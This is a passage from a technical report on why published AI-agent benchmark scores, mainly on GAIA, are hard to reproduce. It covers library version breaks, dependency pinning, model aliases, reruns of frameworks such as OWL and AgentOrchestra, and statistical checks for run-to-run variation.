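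The shared-question analysis gives results close to the uncorrected ones because it excludes few questions, so this closeness is not evidence against the correction. For Opus on Level 2, the gap is 13.7 points, compared with 14.0 uncorrected and 27.9 corrected. The analysis keeps a question if each combination completed at least one of its three attempts, and most of the affected runs were in the third attempt. As a result, only 7 of the 139 questions drop out, and the affected runs on the remaining 132 still count as wrong.

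For Opus with Planner-Actor-Rater on Level 2, the analysis drops 18 runs, 7 of them correct, so it can remove at most 11 of the 43 affected runs. It shows that the seven dropped questions did not cause the uncorrected gaps, but not whether removing the affected runs was right, because most of them remain in the data.

A simple way to test the correction is to find the lowest and highest possible scores. The lowest is the score if the agent had failed every affected run, and the highest is the score if it had solved them all. The table gives these limits, calculated from Starace's counts, with the corrected score between them.

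| Model, level and framework | Affected runs | All failed (%) | Removed (%) | All solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, Level 1, ReAct | 0 of 159 | 83.0 | 83.0 | 83.0 |
| Opus, Level 1, Planner-Actor-Rater | 9 of 159 | 76.1 | 80.7 | 81.8 |
| Opus, Level 1, planner-executor | 25 of 159 | 70.4 | 83.6 | 86.2 |
| Opus, Level 2, ReAct | 0 of 258 | 55.8 | 55.8 | 55.8 |
| Opus, Level 2, Planner-Actor-Rater | 43 of 258 | 69.8 | 83.7 | 86.4 |
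| Opus, Level 2, planner-executor | 53 of 258 | 65.5 | 82.4 | 86.0 |
| Sonnet, Level 2, ReAct | 0 of 258 | 52.3 | 52.3 | 52.3 |
| Sonnet, Level 2, Planner-Actor-Rater | 43 of 258 | 62.0 | 74.4 | 78.7 |
| Sonnet, Level 2, planner-executor | 41 of 258 | 59.7 | 71.0 | 75.6 |

On Level 2, Opus scored between 14.0 and 30.6 points higher with Planner-Actor-Rater than with ReAct, depending on what would have happened in the affected runs. The corrected figure of 27.9 is near the top of that range and is probably somewhat too high if the affected runs were harder than average. The study is good evidence for a lead of at least 14 points in these runs, but weaker evidence for a lead of 28.

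For Opus on Level 1, it is unclear whether planner-executor or ReAct was better, because planner-executor could be anywhere from 12.6 points behind to 3.1 points ahead. For Sonnet on Level 2, Planner-Actor-Rater leads ReAct by 9.7 to 26.4 points, but the 95% confidence interval around the lower figure just includes zero.

The confidence interval for the Opus gap on Level 2 is 6.6 to 22.1 points with affected runs counted as wrong and 21.3 to 35.7 with them removed. Each interval shows how much the gap might change with a different sample of questions, but doesn't include the uncertainty about which treatment of the affected runs is right.

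Scoring only the first attempt would be a better check. The fault affected no Opus runs and only one Sonnet run in that attempt, so this would compare the frameworks on all 139 questions with almost no interference. The intervals would be wider, with one run per question instead of three, but nobody would have to guess how the missing runs would have ended. Starace does not report this comparison but promises to release the logs for each attempt, which would allow others to make it.

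The uncorrected scores would still have helped someone choosing a system in May 2026, who would have wanted to know that it often failed partway through a task, whoever was responsible. They are less useful for judging the frameworks' designs, since much of the difference in scores came from an error code that Anthropic's library did not recognise.

### The patch that Gemini needed

Inspect 0.3.217 needed its own patch for Gemini because it still enforced an outdated restriction on combining Google's built-in search with other tools. Google had lifted the restriction for Gemini 3 models in March 2026, if the request turned on a new setting. An example in Google's documentation uses the setting to combine search with a custom weather tool.

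Starace removed Inspect's check and turned on the setting. The test used a single Level 1 question, which produced an error before the patch and a correct answer after it. Without the patch, none of the 834 planned Gemini runs with Planner-Actor-Rater and planner-executor could have used the same combination of tools. These runs include the best Level 2 result in the main analysis, 86.0% with planner-executor. This fault was much easier to deal with than the one in Anthropic's library because it stopped every run that used the combination.

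Starace writes that Inspect 0.3.219 still lacked support for the setting. However, according to UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026), the release notes for Inspect, version 0.3.218 added support for using Gemini's built-in search alongside other tools on 6 May, three days after 0.3.217. A team repeating the study could probably use a later version instead of the patch, but that version would also include other changes.

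One of those changes affects the tools involved in the Anthropic fault. Since version 0.3.240, released in June, Inspect has supported a newer form of Anthropic's web search on Claude 4.6 and later models, which lets Claude write code to filter a page before the text enters the conversation. Conversations may fill up more slowly, and the harness may delete fewer addresses. UK AISI documents an option that restores the earlier search tool.

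Anyone who stays on the original versions can lose Starace's two patches, because both are edits to installed files, and reinstalling or upgrading the libraries erases them. Pinning the official versions does not restore the patches, but Starace includes the patched files in the project's repository.

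## A breaking library release, and what pinning versions can fix

Anyone repeating Starace's study can apply the same two patches. But version 1.0 of OpenAI's Python library, which programs use to call the company's models, broke many projects at once. After a release like that, each team that reruns an old project may have to find its own fix, and these fixes can differ.

From 6 November 2023, `pip install openai` installed version 1.x, according to Microsoft's guide for Azure customers, *Migrating to the OpenAI Python API library 1.x*. Programs written for version 0.28.1 requested a chat reply with `openai.ChatCompletion.create()`. Under 1.x, they have to create a client and then call `client.chat.completions.create()`. The call for transcribing audio changed too, so the same upgrade could break a framework's calls to both its main model and its speech tool.

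The failure was at least easy to see. The error message, quoted in the forum thread *Is it me or everyone else?*, names the removed call and suggests either running `openai migrate` to convert the code automatically or pinning the library to version 0.28. Automatic conversion did not support Azure. One user in the thread had code that worked locally but failed in a new Docker image. As with MarkItDown, the local installation probably still had the older library.

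Other changes in the release were harder to spot. For example, version 1.x automatically retries some failed requests. If a framework had no retries of its own, a brief server fault that used to end a run might now only delay it, so the framework's score could rise without any change to its design.

Error names also changed, for example from `InvalidRequestError` to `BadRequestError`. Python looks up the name in an error handler only when an error occurs. A team could therefore convert every model call, see the example script succeed, and still have a framework that crashes on the first bad request, where the original would have recovered.

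Going back to 0.28 was not always possible, because other libraries began to require the new version. LiteLLM, which lets programs call models from many companies through one interface, also made a breaking release, which requires version 1.0.0 or later of OpenAI's library (LiteLLM's *Migration Guide*). A framework that uses both this release and old OpenAI calls cannot run in one environment until someone changes its code.

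### Two testers, two repairs

Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, tested how well published research code runs. They collected 31 language-model safety benchmarks released between November 2022 and November 2024, 27 of which had public repositories. The benchmarks cover jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training), prompt injection (instructions hidden in the text a model reads) and hallucination. They are not agent frameworks, but most use the same OpenAI library.

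Two doctoral researchers, one junior and one senior, independently followed each repository's instructions on the same server. They gave up on a repository after four hours of setup and debugging. When their results differed, the study used the better one. The work took more than 220 person-hours.

The main finding is that 39% of the benchmarks ran without modification, as a share of all 31 papers, including those that released no code. The published percentages imply that 12 benchmarks ran unmodified, 9 ran after repairs, 3 did not run and 7 had no code to test. Half of the 24 repositories with code therefore worked unmodified. The paper also reports that 61% of repositories need modifications, but that figure includes the papers without code and the repositories that never ran.

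The most common problems were mismatched library versions and file paths that existed only on the original developer's machine. The agreement statistics imply that the two researchers disagreed about whether 2 of the 24 repositories ran at all.

The OpenAI library appeared in 21 of the 27 repositories, and 6 of those had version problems. Four used the old calls without stating a library version. They would fail on a new installation, which would use version 1.x, but installing 0.28.1 should fix this. The other two mixed old and new calls, so no single version could run all of their code.

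One of the two testers repaired these repositories by rewriting the calls according to OpenAI's migration guide. The other either wrote wrappers that translated between the old and new calls or changed the library's internals at runtime. Both approaches produced working code, but two teams that made these different repairs for separate papers would probably have reported results on the same benchmark without mentioning the difference.

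Chu and colleagues did not measure whether the results would have differed. They cite user reports that different versions of the library can produce different responses to the same prompt with the same random seed, but this is weak evidence because a model's output can vary between identical requests anyway. Retries are a more plausible cause of different results. If a jailbreak benchmark counts an empty reply as a refusal, a repair that retries failed requests would record fewer empty replies than one that doesn't, and the model would look less safe.

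The study is good evidence that people repair the same code in different ways, but not that those repairs change scores. It doesn't cover code released after November 2024, and the share of repositories that ran showed no significant trend over the two years it does cover.

### From a version range to a saved web page

Pinning would have prevented the failures in the four repositories that used only the old calls. Pinning has several levels, and each prevents failures that the previous one allows.

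The loosest pin is a version range. With the line `openai>=0.27,<1` in a project's requirements, pip installs the newest release below version 1. This range would have excluded the November 2023 release while allowing bug fixes. But the person who writes the range has to guess which future release will break the project. MarkItDown's breaking release was 0.1.0, so `markitdown<1` would have allowed it.

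Pinning an exact version, such as `openai==0.28.1`, means that pip installs the same release of that library every time. The *Repeatable Installs* page of pip's documentation describes exact pins as protection against bugs and incompatibilities in new releases. Pinning one library does not fix the versions of the other libraries it needs, known as indirect dependencies.

In November 2024, a new release of httpx, the package OpenAI's library uses to send requests, broke the library. Version 0.28.0 of httpx no longer accepted a setting called "proxies" that OpenAI's code still passed to it. In the forum thread *TypeError*, a user on version 1.44.0 of OpenAI's library reported that a working program had suddenly started to fail. Pinning OpenAI's library to 1.44.0 would not have prevented this, because that version allowed the new httpx to be installed.

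OpenAI fixed its library on 28 November with a code change titled *fix(client): compat with new httpx 0.28.0 release* (2024), and Anthropic made a change with the same title that day. An unpinned httpx could therefore block a framework's access to both companies' models at once. The user in the thread could not upgrade to OpenAI's fixed version. A reply in another thread, *Error with OpenAI 1.56.0*, suggests installing an httpx version below 0.28 in a separate step afterwards.

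A lock file prevents this kind of failure by listing the exact version of every installed library, including indirect dependencies. The command `pip freeze` can produce one. For the program in the thread, the relevant lines might have been:

```
httpx==0.27.2
openai==1.44.0
```

With the option `--no-deps`, pip installs only what is on the list. A pinned list will also reproduce a broken installation exactly. In a third thread, *Client = OpenAI() returns error*, a user posted a list of 15 exactly pinned packages that included OpenAI's library at 1.55.2 and httpx at 0.28.0. Those two versions are incompatible, so everyone who installs from that list gets the same error. A team should create its lock file from the installation that produced the published score, before upgrading anything.

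A lock file can also include a hash for each package, a short code calculated from the file's contents:

```
openai==1.44.0 --hash=sha256:...
```

If the downloaded file doesn't match its recorded hash, pip will not install it. This protects against a file that someone has altered without changing its version number. PyPI, the public index that pip normally downloads from, already forbids such changes, so hashes mainly protect against an attack on the index itself. The hashes need to be in the project's own files, because an attacker who controls the index could supply a matching hash along with the altered file.

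Hashes do not help if the package index is offline or a package has disappeared. pip can also collect all of a project's packages into one archive, which installs without the index. The archive may not work on a different operating system or type of processor.

Even a complete lock file leaves out Python itself and programs such as FFmpeg, which MarkItDown needs for transcription. A container image includes them. Developers usually build an image from a Dockerfile, a list of steps that begins with an existing base image. A line such as `FROM alpine:3.21` selects the base image by its tag, a label that the publisher can move. According to Docker's *Building best practices*, this tag might mean version 3.21.1 at one time and 3.21.4 three months later. Adding a digest, which is a hash of the image, fixes the exact one:

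```
FROM alpine:3.21@sha256:a8560b36...
```

This fixes only the starting point, so a rebuild can still bring in newer packages if a later line in the Dockerfile installs them without versions. Two machines can also build different images from the same Dockerfile on the same day, because Docker reuses the saved results of earlier steps when it has them. Keeping the finished image and publishing its digest is safer. The image also preserves manual changes to installed libraries, such as Starace's two patches, which a lock file would miss. Only one of the repositories that Chu and colleagues evaluated offered a container.

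Agents that write code may also write it for a different library version from the one installed. Zhu and colleagues recommend stating tool and package versions in the prompt. Otherwise, a model that learned the old OpenAI calls could use them in an environment that supports only the new ones, and fail the task for reasons unrelated to its ability.

At the last level, a team can save copies of material from outside the machine, namely web pages and tool replies. Saved pages would have helped with OSWorld's Chrome tasks, which broke when live websites changed. Many of the graders found items by their position or label in a page's code, so they would have kept working on the saved copies.

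*AgentSPEX* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework that records every model response and tool result in a run, along with the state of the conversation at each step. To test a change to one step without rerunning the earlier ones, a developer can replay the recording up to that step and continue live from there. Another team could also use the recordings to see exactly what a search engine returned during the original run.

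Saved replies work only for requests that the original agent made. If the original agent searched for "museum visitors 2019" and the rerun agent searches for "2019 museum attendance", there may be no saved result. The team then has to either return an error, which penalises the agent for its wording, or send the search to the live service, whose results may have changed since the original run. Saving more pages and building a small search engine over them makes such gaps less common, but it also makes the task easier or harder than searching the real web, so the scores may not be comparable with the original ones.

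### Model names that point to different models

A team using a hosted model can usually do no more than request an exact version by name. Many programs instead use an alias, a general name such as "opus" that the provider can later switch to a different model.

In *Toward Agentic Governance*, Zhang, Chu and Krishnan (2026) tested an alias in Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line agent. They showed models a forum post and a comment that challenged it, then asked how the post's author would probably respond. The model could write a reply or stay silent, which they counted as declining.

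On r/buildapc, a Reddit forum about building computers, the agent declined 32% of challenges when it used the default alias, which pointed to Claude Opus 4.6 at the time. With Opus 4.7 selected by its exact name, the same agent declined 7%. Opus 4.7 declined 8% when the researchers called it directly, without Claude Code. The two versions barely differed on Moltbook, the other platform in the study.

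The paper's introduction attributes the 25-point difference on r/buildapc to a silent change of model version. A breakdown in the appendix instead attributes about 2.5 points to the model version, 12.5 to the software that Claude Code puts around the model, and 10 to Claude Code's default system prompt (the instructions it sends before the user's text). This is puzzling at first, because Claude Code and its default prompt were supposedly the same in both tests.

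One explanation that fits the numbers is that Claude Code made Opus 4.6 decline more often but had little effect on Opus 4.7. If so, changing the model version would matter little when a team calls the model directly but a great deal inside Claude Code. Because the effects of the version and the surrounding software would interact, the share attributed to each would depend on which one the researchers changed first.

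The data are too limited to confirm this. The 7% comes from 1,000 records, but the 32% comes from only 40 and has a margin of error of about 15 points either way. The steps in the breakdown are just as uncertain.

Zhang and colleagues provide stronger evidence that the model version itself can matter. They called OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 directly, with the same prompts and forum posts. Across nine communities, the newer model declined 27.9 percentage points more often. The difference was 50.3 points on r/Showerthoughts but only 3.3 on r/buildapc, so a check on one forum could have missed it almost entirely. An alias that switched from one model to the other would have mixed their results, which using exact model names would have prevented.

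A new model version that gives up more often would lose points on GAIA, because a run has to end in an answer. How often a model declines to answer is not itself a benchmark score, though, since declining may be the right choice.

Even an exact model name stops working when the provider retires the model, as happened to MASLab's audio tool. Some providers have also changed the model behind a name without notice.

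The number of requests a team sends at once can also matter. Zhang and colleagues first ran Claude Code with more than four workers in parallel and exceeded Anthropic's rate limits. Their program recorded the resulting errors as decisions not to reply. In the two Moltbook communities most affected, about 82% of the records were errors. Reducing the number of workers to one or two, which would not change a lock file, brought the error rate below 2%.

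### When a newer model lowers the score

If the original model is no longer available, a team has to use a different one, and the obvious choice is its successor. The successor may score lower, as Wang and colleagues found when they ran three coding agents on the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, each with Claude Opus 4.5 and then with Opus 4.6.

| Agent | Opus 4.5 (%) | Opus 4.6 (%) | Change (points) |
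|---|---|---|---|
| Live-SWE-agent | 78.0 | 71.2 | −6.8 |
| AgentSPEX | 77.2 | 77.0 | −0.2 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 76.8 | 75.6 | −1.2 |

Live-SWE-agent, which is designed to improve itself while it works, scores highest with the older model and lowest with the newer one. A paper comparing these agents could have reached opposite conclusions about it depending on which model was current at the time.

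The changes correspond to 34, 1 and 6 issues. Wang and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars for these scores, and they set the temperature to 1.0, which allows a fair amount of randomness. On the same benchmark, Bjarnason and colleagues found gaps of up to 6.0 points between repeated runs of one setup, so chance could easily explain the drop for mini-SWE-agent. Chance is a less likely explanation for the 6.8-point drop for Live-SWE-agent, which is larger than any of those gaps, though Bjarnason and colleagues tested different setups. The Opus 4.5 score for Live-SWE-agent is also partly an average with a previously published result.

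Wang and colleagues suggest that agents are more sensitive to model changes when their prompts and control logic are mixed together in Python code. AgentSPEX keeps its workflows in separate, readable files, and its score hardly changed. They may be right, but they tested only three agents, one of which they built, on one benchmark with one pair of models. mini-SWE-agent's score was nearly as stable. A better test would be to write the same agent both ways and run each version several times with both models.

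Suppose a team trying to reproduce a score reruns Live-SWE-agent with Opus 4.6 and gets 71.2%. Someone who compares this with the original 78.0% could easily conclude that the original result was inflated, when the change of model accounts for some or all of the difference. Even with an otherwise perfect copy of the original software, the team would need another run on Opus 4.5 to separate the two explanations.

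Search engines and live websites are even harder to pin, because they usually don't offer old versions. A search company can change its ranking at any time, and a site can change a page between two runs on the same day.

### The case against strict pinning

The most serious drawback of pinning is the security risk. Docker warns that anyone who pins an image by digest also opts out of automatic security fixes, and it recommends rebuilding images often with updated libraries. This matters more for agents than for most research software. A GAIA agent opens web pages and files that nobody on the team has checked, and it may process them with libraries that have publicly known vulnerabilities. A team that runs an old environment should isolate it from its other systems and give it access only to accounts whose loss would do little harm.

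Old versions also become harder to combine with newer software. Two frameworks may need incompatible versions of the same library, so a team comparing them has to install each in a separate environment. A pinned framework can also miss newer features. OpenAI now describes the Responses API as the main way to call its models. It promises indefinite support for the calls introduced in version 1.0 but refers to them as the "previous standard". A framework pinned to an early 1.x release can keep using those calls, but its library has no built-in support for the Responses API.

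Pinning also raises a scientific objection, because an environment preserved from 2023 shows how a framework performed with 2023 software. Someone choosing a framework today will use current libraries and a current model, and may not care whether the old score was accurate. If a framework works only with one exact set of versions, users should know about that weakness, and strict pinning can hide it.

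These objections are reasons to run a current version, with updated libraries, alongside the pinned version, which keeps the original ones. If both use the same model and services during the same week, the comparison also shows how much the software updates changed the score.

Suppose a framework's reported score was 60%. If the archived version now averages 59% over several runs and the current version averages 52%, the updates probably caused most of the loss, and the team can look for the library responsible. If both average 52%, the updates probably aren't the cause, and the team should look at the model, the outside services, the grader and the original evaluation. If the archived version scores 52% and the current one 59%, the old software may no longer work properly with today's services, so its low score is weak evidence against the original claim.

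Running both versions roughly doubles the cost. The first round of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost about $1.84 per run on average. At that rate, one pass through GAIA's 165 validation questions would cost around $300, although the price varies widely with the model and the framework. A team that cannot afford this could first run the archived version on a sample of questions and pay for the full set only if the results differ.

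The archived version also has to be run while the provider still offers the original model. The best time to run it on a second machine is therefore before publication, when the original developers are available to explain any difference in the results.

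## Published GAIA frameworks rerun by other teams

Three papers reran published frameworks on the GAIA validation set, and each team had a framework of its own to compare them with. Huang and colleagues rebuilt OWL-Roleplaying, a multi-agent framework, for MASLab. *OAgents* (Zhu, Qin and colleagues, 2025) describes reruns of OWL-Roleplaying and Open Deep Research. *MiroFlow* (Su, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes reruns of OWL and another multi-agent framework, AgentOrchestra.

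| Framework | Rerun by | Reported score (%) | Rerun (%) | Drop (points) | Drop (tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWL-Roleplaying | Huang and colleagues | 58.2 | 33.9 | 24.2 | 40 |
| OWL-Roleplaying | *OAgents* | 58.2 | 53.3 | 4.8 | 8 |
| OWL (version not stated) | Su and colleagues | 69.7 | 53.9 | 15.8 | 26 |
| AgentOrchestra | Su and colleagues | 82.4 | 54.6 | 27.8 | 46 |
| Open Deep Research | *OAgents* | 55.2 | 49.7 | 5.5 | 9 |

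All five reruns scored lower than the original, and each team's own framework beat the ones the team reran. The drops have different causes, and at least one is mostly due to a difference in how the two teams counted attempts.

### How closely MASLab copies the originals

MASLab lists 24 methods, including two single-model baselines and the team's own agent. Huang and colleagues checked their versions against the official code by comparing outputs step by step. For ADAS, a method that designs agents automatically, they report identical output with GPT-3.5 at temperature zero. For AFlow, which searches for good workflows, their version reached 65.20% test accuracy and the official code 65.06%. EvoMAC's developers supplied their own code.

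Other methods changed more, including LLM-Debate, in which several models criticise each other's answers. Its official code did not run as published and often failed when extracting the final answer. Huang and colleagues fixed the code and had a model combine the answers instead, which they say improved performance significantly. A rebuilt method can therefore score higher than the original for reasons unrelated to its central idea.

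Huang and colleagues simplified OWL-Roleplaying to make the code more readable and cheaper to run. They kept its main process but reduced the number of retries, restricted the web tool and simplified the memory. Comparing outputs step by step would probably not show how these changes affect performance, because the two versions can match at every step until a web page fails to load, when the original tries again and the simplified version stops. A GAIA score for the official OWL code under the same conditions would have measured the difference, but they do not report one.

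### Two agents with the same tools

Huang and colleagues used GAIA to compare OWL-Roleplaying with MASLab-ReAct, a simpler agent they built on OWL's toolkit. Both had the same tools and at most 12 turns per task. The web tool allowed at most 10 interactions, 30 seconds to reach a site, and 20 seconds for a page to load. The table shows how many tasks each agent solved, calculated from the published percentages.

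| Model | Agent | Level 1 (of 53) | Level 2 (of 86) | Level 3 (of 26) | All (of 165) | Text tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | OWL-Roleplaying | 23 | 26 | 7 | 56 | 84,586 |
| GPT-4.1 | MASLab-ReAct | 30 | 41 | 5 | 76 | 31,303 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | OWL-Roleplaying | 19 | 22 | 3 | 44 | 64,206 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | MASLab-ReAct | 18 | 23 | 3 | 44 | 36,935 |

With GPT-4.1, MASLab-ReAct solved 20 more tasks than the other agent and used 37% as many tokens. With GPT-4.1 mini, the two agents solved the same number, and MASLab-ReAct used 58% as many tokens. The paper's general statement that its own agent performs best is therefore true only with the larger model.

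Huang and colleagues also sorted OWL-Roleplaying's failures with GPT-4.1 by cause. The framework failed 109 tasks (66%). The percentages imply that 49 failures were tool errors (45.0% of failures, or about 30% of all tasks), 40 were wrong answers and 20 had other causes. The researchers mention that the web tool was occasionally unstable.

OWL-Roleplaying would have scored 63.6% if it had solved all 49 tasks that had tool errors. The errors probably lowered its score by less than this implies, because the agent could have failed some of those tasks even with working tools. MASLab-ReAct solved 76 tasks with the same toolkit, so the tools worked at least some of the time. OWL-Roleplaying used almost three times as many tokens, and if it also made more tool calls, it had more chances to hit an error.

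The shared limits may also have affected the two agents differently. In OWL-Roleplaying, one agent gives instructions and another carries them out, so part of each conversation is coordination. Huang and colleagues chose the limits and also wrote the agent that did better under them. There is no sign that they chose the limits to favour it, but the result is evidence about how OWL-Roleplaying performs under tight limits, and its developers may never have intended it to run that way.

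### Finding the right OWL score

Su and colleagues' comparison table lists OWL's reported score with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as 69.7%. MASLab's version scored 35.8 points lower, but the 69.7% is almost certainly for a different version of OWL.

*OAgents* lists two versions of OWL. OWL-Workforce, which has a planner, a coordinator and specialised workers, scored 69.09% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and other models. OWL-Roleplaying scored 58.18% with GPT-4o, o3-mini and other models. The scores by level for OWL-Workforce match the ones Su and colleagues give for OWL, except for one Level 2 question. Because MASLab uses OWL-Roleplaying, the right comparison for its result is 58.18%, and the drop is 24.2 points.

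Even OWL's 58.18% may be too high for a fair comparison, because a separate table in *OAgents* labels it as pass@3, the best of three attempts. The OAgents team's rerun of OWL-Roleplaying scored 53.33% on pass@1. *Coding Agents with Multimodal Browsing are Generalist Problem Solvers* (2025) reports the 58.18% only as a "resolve rate" and compares it with its own agent's 64.24%. The main results table in *OAgents* also omits the pass@3 label for OWL, although it includes one for its own framework.

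If the label is right, it is enough to explain the 4.8-point drop in that rerun. The OAgents framework itself scored 66.67% on pass@1 and 73.93% on pass@3, a difference of 7.3 points.

### Why the MASLab gap has no single cause

Several things changed between the reported score for OWL-Roleplaying and the MASLab result.

| What changed | Reported score (58.2%) | MASLab (33.9%) | Likely effect on the MASLab score |
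|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | GPT-4o, o3-mini and others | GPT-4.1 | Higher |
| Attempts | Best of three, according to *OAgents* | Apparently one | Lower |
| Limits | Looser | 12 turns, 10 web interactions, fewer retries | Lower |
| Tools and memory | OWL's own | Shared toolkit and simplified memory | Unclear |
| Grader | Presumably GAIA's exact matching | A language model by default | Higher |

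The change of model probably didn't cause the lower score, since GPT-4.1 scored about ten points higher than GPT-4o when the OAgents team ran its own framework with both. The grader probably didn't cause it either, because MASLab uses a language model to judge an answer's meaning instead of requiring an exact match. However, Huang and colleagues found on a mathematics benchmark that changing the grader can change how methods rank.

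The 12-turn limit alone is a poor explanation for OWL-Roleplaying's lower score in MASLab. Compared with the pass@1 rerun in *OAgents*, the MASLab version solved 15 fewer Level 1 tasks, 17 fewer Level 2 tasks and the same number of Level 3 tasks. Level 1 questions usually need only about five steps, and a tight limit should affect Level 3 most. When Su and colleagues varied the turn limit in MiroFlow, accuracy rose with more turns and then levelled off, and harder questions benefited more. A stronger model could have offset some of the limit's effect on Level 3, and 26 questions are too few to be sure.

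Web faults and short timeouts fit the pattern better, because they can end an easy task as well as a hard one. Differences in tools can matter this much. In tests with GPT-4.1, the OAgents framework solved 12 more tasks (7.3 points) when it read web pages through the Jina service instead of a text browser. With an improved file toolkit, it solved 20 of 27 tasks with attachments, up from 13, including all three audio tasks, none of which it had solved before.

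Small text-processing steps can change scores even more. MiroFlow scored 59.6% with no processing of its input or output, and 73.9% when a second model rewrote its final response in the required format. That 14.3-point gain is larger than many published differences between frameworks.

These effects can't simply be added together. Suppose a page takes 25 seconds to load, but MASLab's tool times out after 20 and the agent, with no retries left, guesses wrong. A longer timeout, another retry or a faster website might each have prevented the failure, so the timeout, the retry limit and the slow website are equally responsible. A log that records the failure as a "tool error" omits two of these causes.

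*OAgents* also reruns its agent when the answer is empty or "Unable to determine", to allow for unstable networks. If the team applied this rule to OWL-Roleplaying too, its run (53.3%) and MASLab's (33.9%) handled a type of failure that was common in MASLab differently. To separate the causes, someone would have to run the official code and the MASLab version with the same model in the same week, then restore the retries, the timeouts and the turn limit one at a time and in combination.

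### MiroFlow's reruns and stability ratings

Su and colleagues reran OWL and AgentOrchestra following the papers and installation instructions, fixing notable bugs and retrying failed network connections. OWL still scored 53.9%, down from the published 69.7%, and AgentOrchestra scored 54.6%, down from 82.4%. The team says the lower scores do not necessarily invalidate the original claims.

Su and colleagues do not say which version of OWL they ran. The reported score belongs to OWL-Workforce, but *OAgents*, written in June 2025, describes the role-playing version as the open-source one. If Su and colleagues ran OWL-Roleplaying, their 15.8-point drop comes from comparing two different methods. Their 53.9% is only one task above the 53.3% in *OAgents*, which fits this explanation but could easily be a coincidence.

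The reported Level 1 score of 78.8% doesn't match any whole number of correct answers out of 53, but it does match 41 out of 52. The overall score is consistent with 41 correct Level 1 answers and a full total of 165 questions, so one question may have been left out of the Level 1 total. This makes little difference here, but counts would have been easier to check than percentages.

The AgentOrchestra drop is harder to explain. AgentOrchestra solved 16 fewer tasks on Level 1, 25 fewer on Level 2 and 5 fewer on Level 3. It uses several models, including OpenAI's computer-use model, so it depends on more outside services than a framework with one model. Su and colleagues do not list the versions they used or say what failed, so the cause could be the installation, the services or the original evaluation.

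They also rate the stability of seven open-source frameworks:

- "Poor", for frameworks that are difficult to reproduce: OWL and AgentOrchestra.
- "Fair", for frameworks that can be reproduced in a well-maintained environment: AWorld, Tongyi DeepResearch and JoyAgent.
- "Good", for frameworks with special features that make them more robust: smolagents and MiroFlow.

Su and colleagues base the ratings on qualitative judgments of how much effort reproduction takes and how much performance varies. They publish reruns only for the two frameworks rated "Poor" and figures for variation only for MiroFlow. The scale is also inconsistent, because a framework earns the top rating, "Good", for its design instead of for a successful rerun.

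Su and colleagues rate the stability of smolagents as "Good" and list its score as 49.7%. That score appears to come from the rerun of Open Deep Research in *OAgents*, which reports the same figure under the label "Smolagents". *OAgents*, however, calls the result a significant degradation and takes it as evidence of poor reproducibility. *JoyAgent-JDGenie* copied both Open Deep Research scores from *OAgents* because rerunning the systems would have cost too much.

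Su and colleagues also had an interest in the outcome. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, their own framework, MiroFlow, scored 73.1% in its standard mode, below the reported scores of AgentOrchestra (82.4%) and JoyAgent (75.2%). It reached 82.4%, tying with AgentOrchestra, only by combining answers from several agents. AgentOrchestra scored lower in their rerun, which put MiroFlow's combined result ahead. They did not publish a rerun of JoyAgent.

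Their evidence about the causes of instability is more useful than the ratings. In one example, MiroFlow had to find the numbers of certain references in a paper on trans fatty acids. The correct answer included number 29, but on the first attempt the search returned a copy with only 28 references. MiroFlow also failed on another attempt, though it could have succeeded because the search returned a copy with a longer list.

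They also measured how much MiroFlow's own scores varied. In the default setup, the standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the average, was 1.21 points. Without automatic retries, it rose to 1.70 and the average score fell by 2.9 points. Without standardised prompts and answers, it rose to 2.43 and the average fell by 3.4 points. These figures appear to come from only three runs each. With so few runs, a standard deviation of 1.21 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.6 to 7.6, so the apparent gain in stability from these features could be luck.

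### A first check for chance

How large does a drop have to be before chance becomes an unlikely explanation? A simple check treats each run as a random sample of questions. If an agent scores $p$ on $n$ questions, the standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error, is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{165}} \approx 0.038$$

for a score of 60% on GAIA, or 3.8 percentage points. The difference between two independent runs has a standard error $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, about 5.4 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so chance alone could produce a difference of up to about 10.6 points.

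The drops of 15.8, 24.2 and 27.8 points are too large for this explanation, but the two smaller drops, both from *OAgents*, are well within the range.

But this is only a first check, because a rerun uses the same questions. An agent that always solved the same 99 GAIA questions and failed the other 66 would score 60% every time. Even a one-point drop would then mean that something had changed, although the formula would allow a drop of 10.6 points.

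*Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* reports two runs of Leni on SpreadsheetBench, a set of 400 spreadsheet tasks. Leni solved 356 tasks in the first run and 365 in the second, two days later with the same configuration. The difference of 2.3 points is within the first check's margin for chance, about 4.2 points. But only 11 tasks changed outcome, ten of them from failure to success, and server downtime had affected the earlier run. The first check would have missed this fault because, unlike a paired test, it doesn't account for which tasks changed.

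A better check uses only $\sigma_w^2$, the within-question term in the variance formula from Mustahsan and colleagues. If the agent solves question $i$ with probability $p_i$, the standard error of the difference between two single runs is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{same questions}} = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma_w^2}{n}}, \qquad \sigma_w^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i)$$

Questions that the agent solves half the time add the most to the sum, while those it always solves or always fails add nothing. A team has to run the same questions many times to estimate $\sigma_w^2$.

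### Sixty-four attempts at every question

In October 2025, Mustahsan and colleagues gave GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, 64 attempts at each of the 165 GAIA validation questions. A third model, o4-mini, graded the answers.

They summarised the results with the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC, which comes from research on the reliability of measurements:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}$$

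Here $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between questions. An ICC of 1 means each question always gives the same result, while an ICC near 0 means knowing the question barely helps predict whether the agent will succeed. Mustahsan and colleagues call values of at least 0.75 good and values below 0.50 poor.

The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, shows the standard deviation of a single run's score when the questions stay the same.

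| Level | Model | Accuracy (%) | ICC | Run-to-run standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
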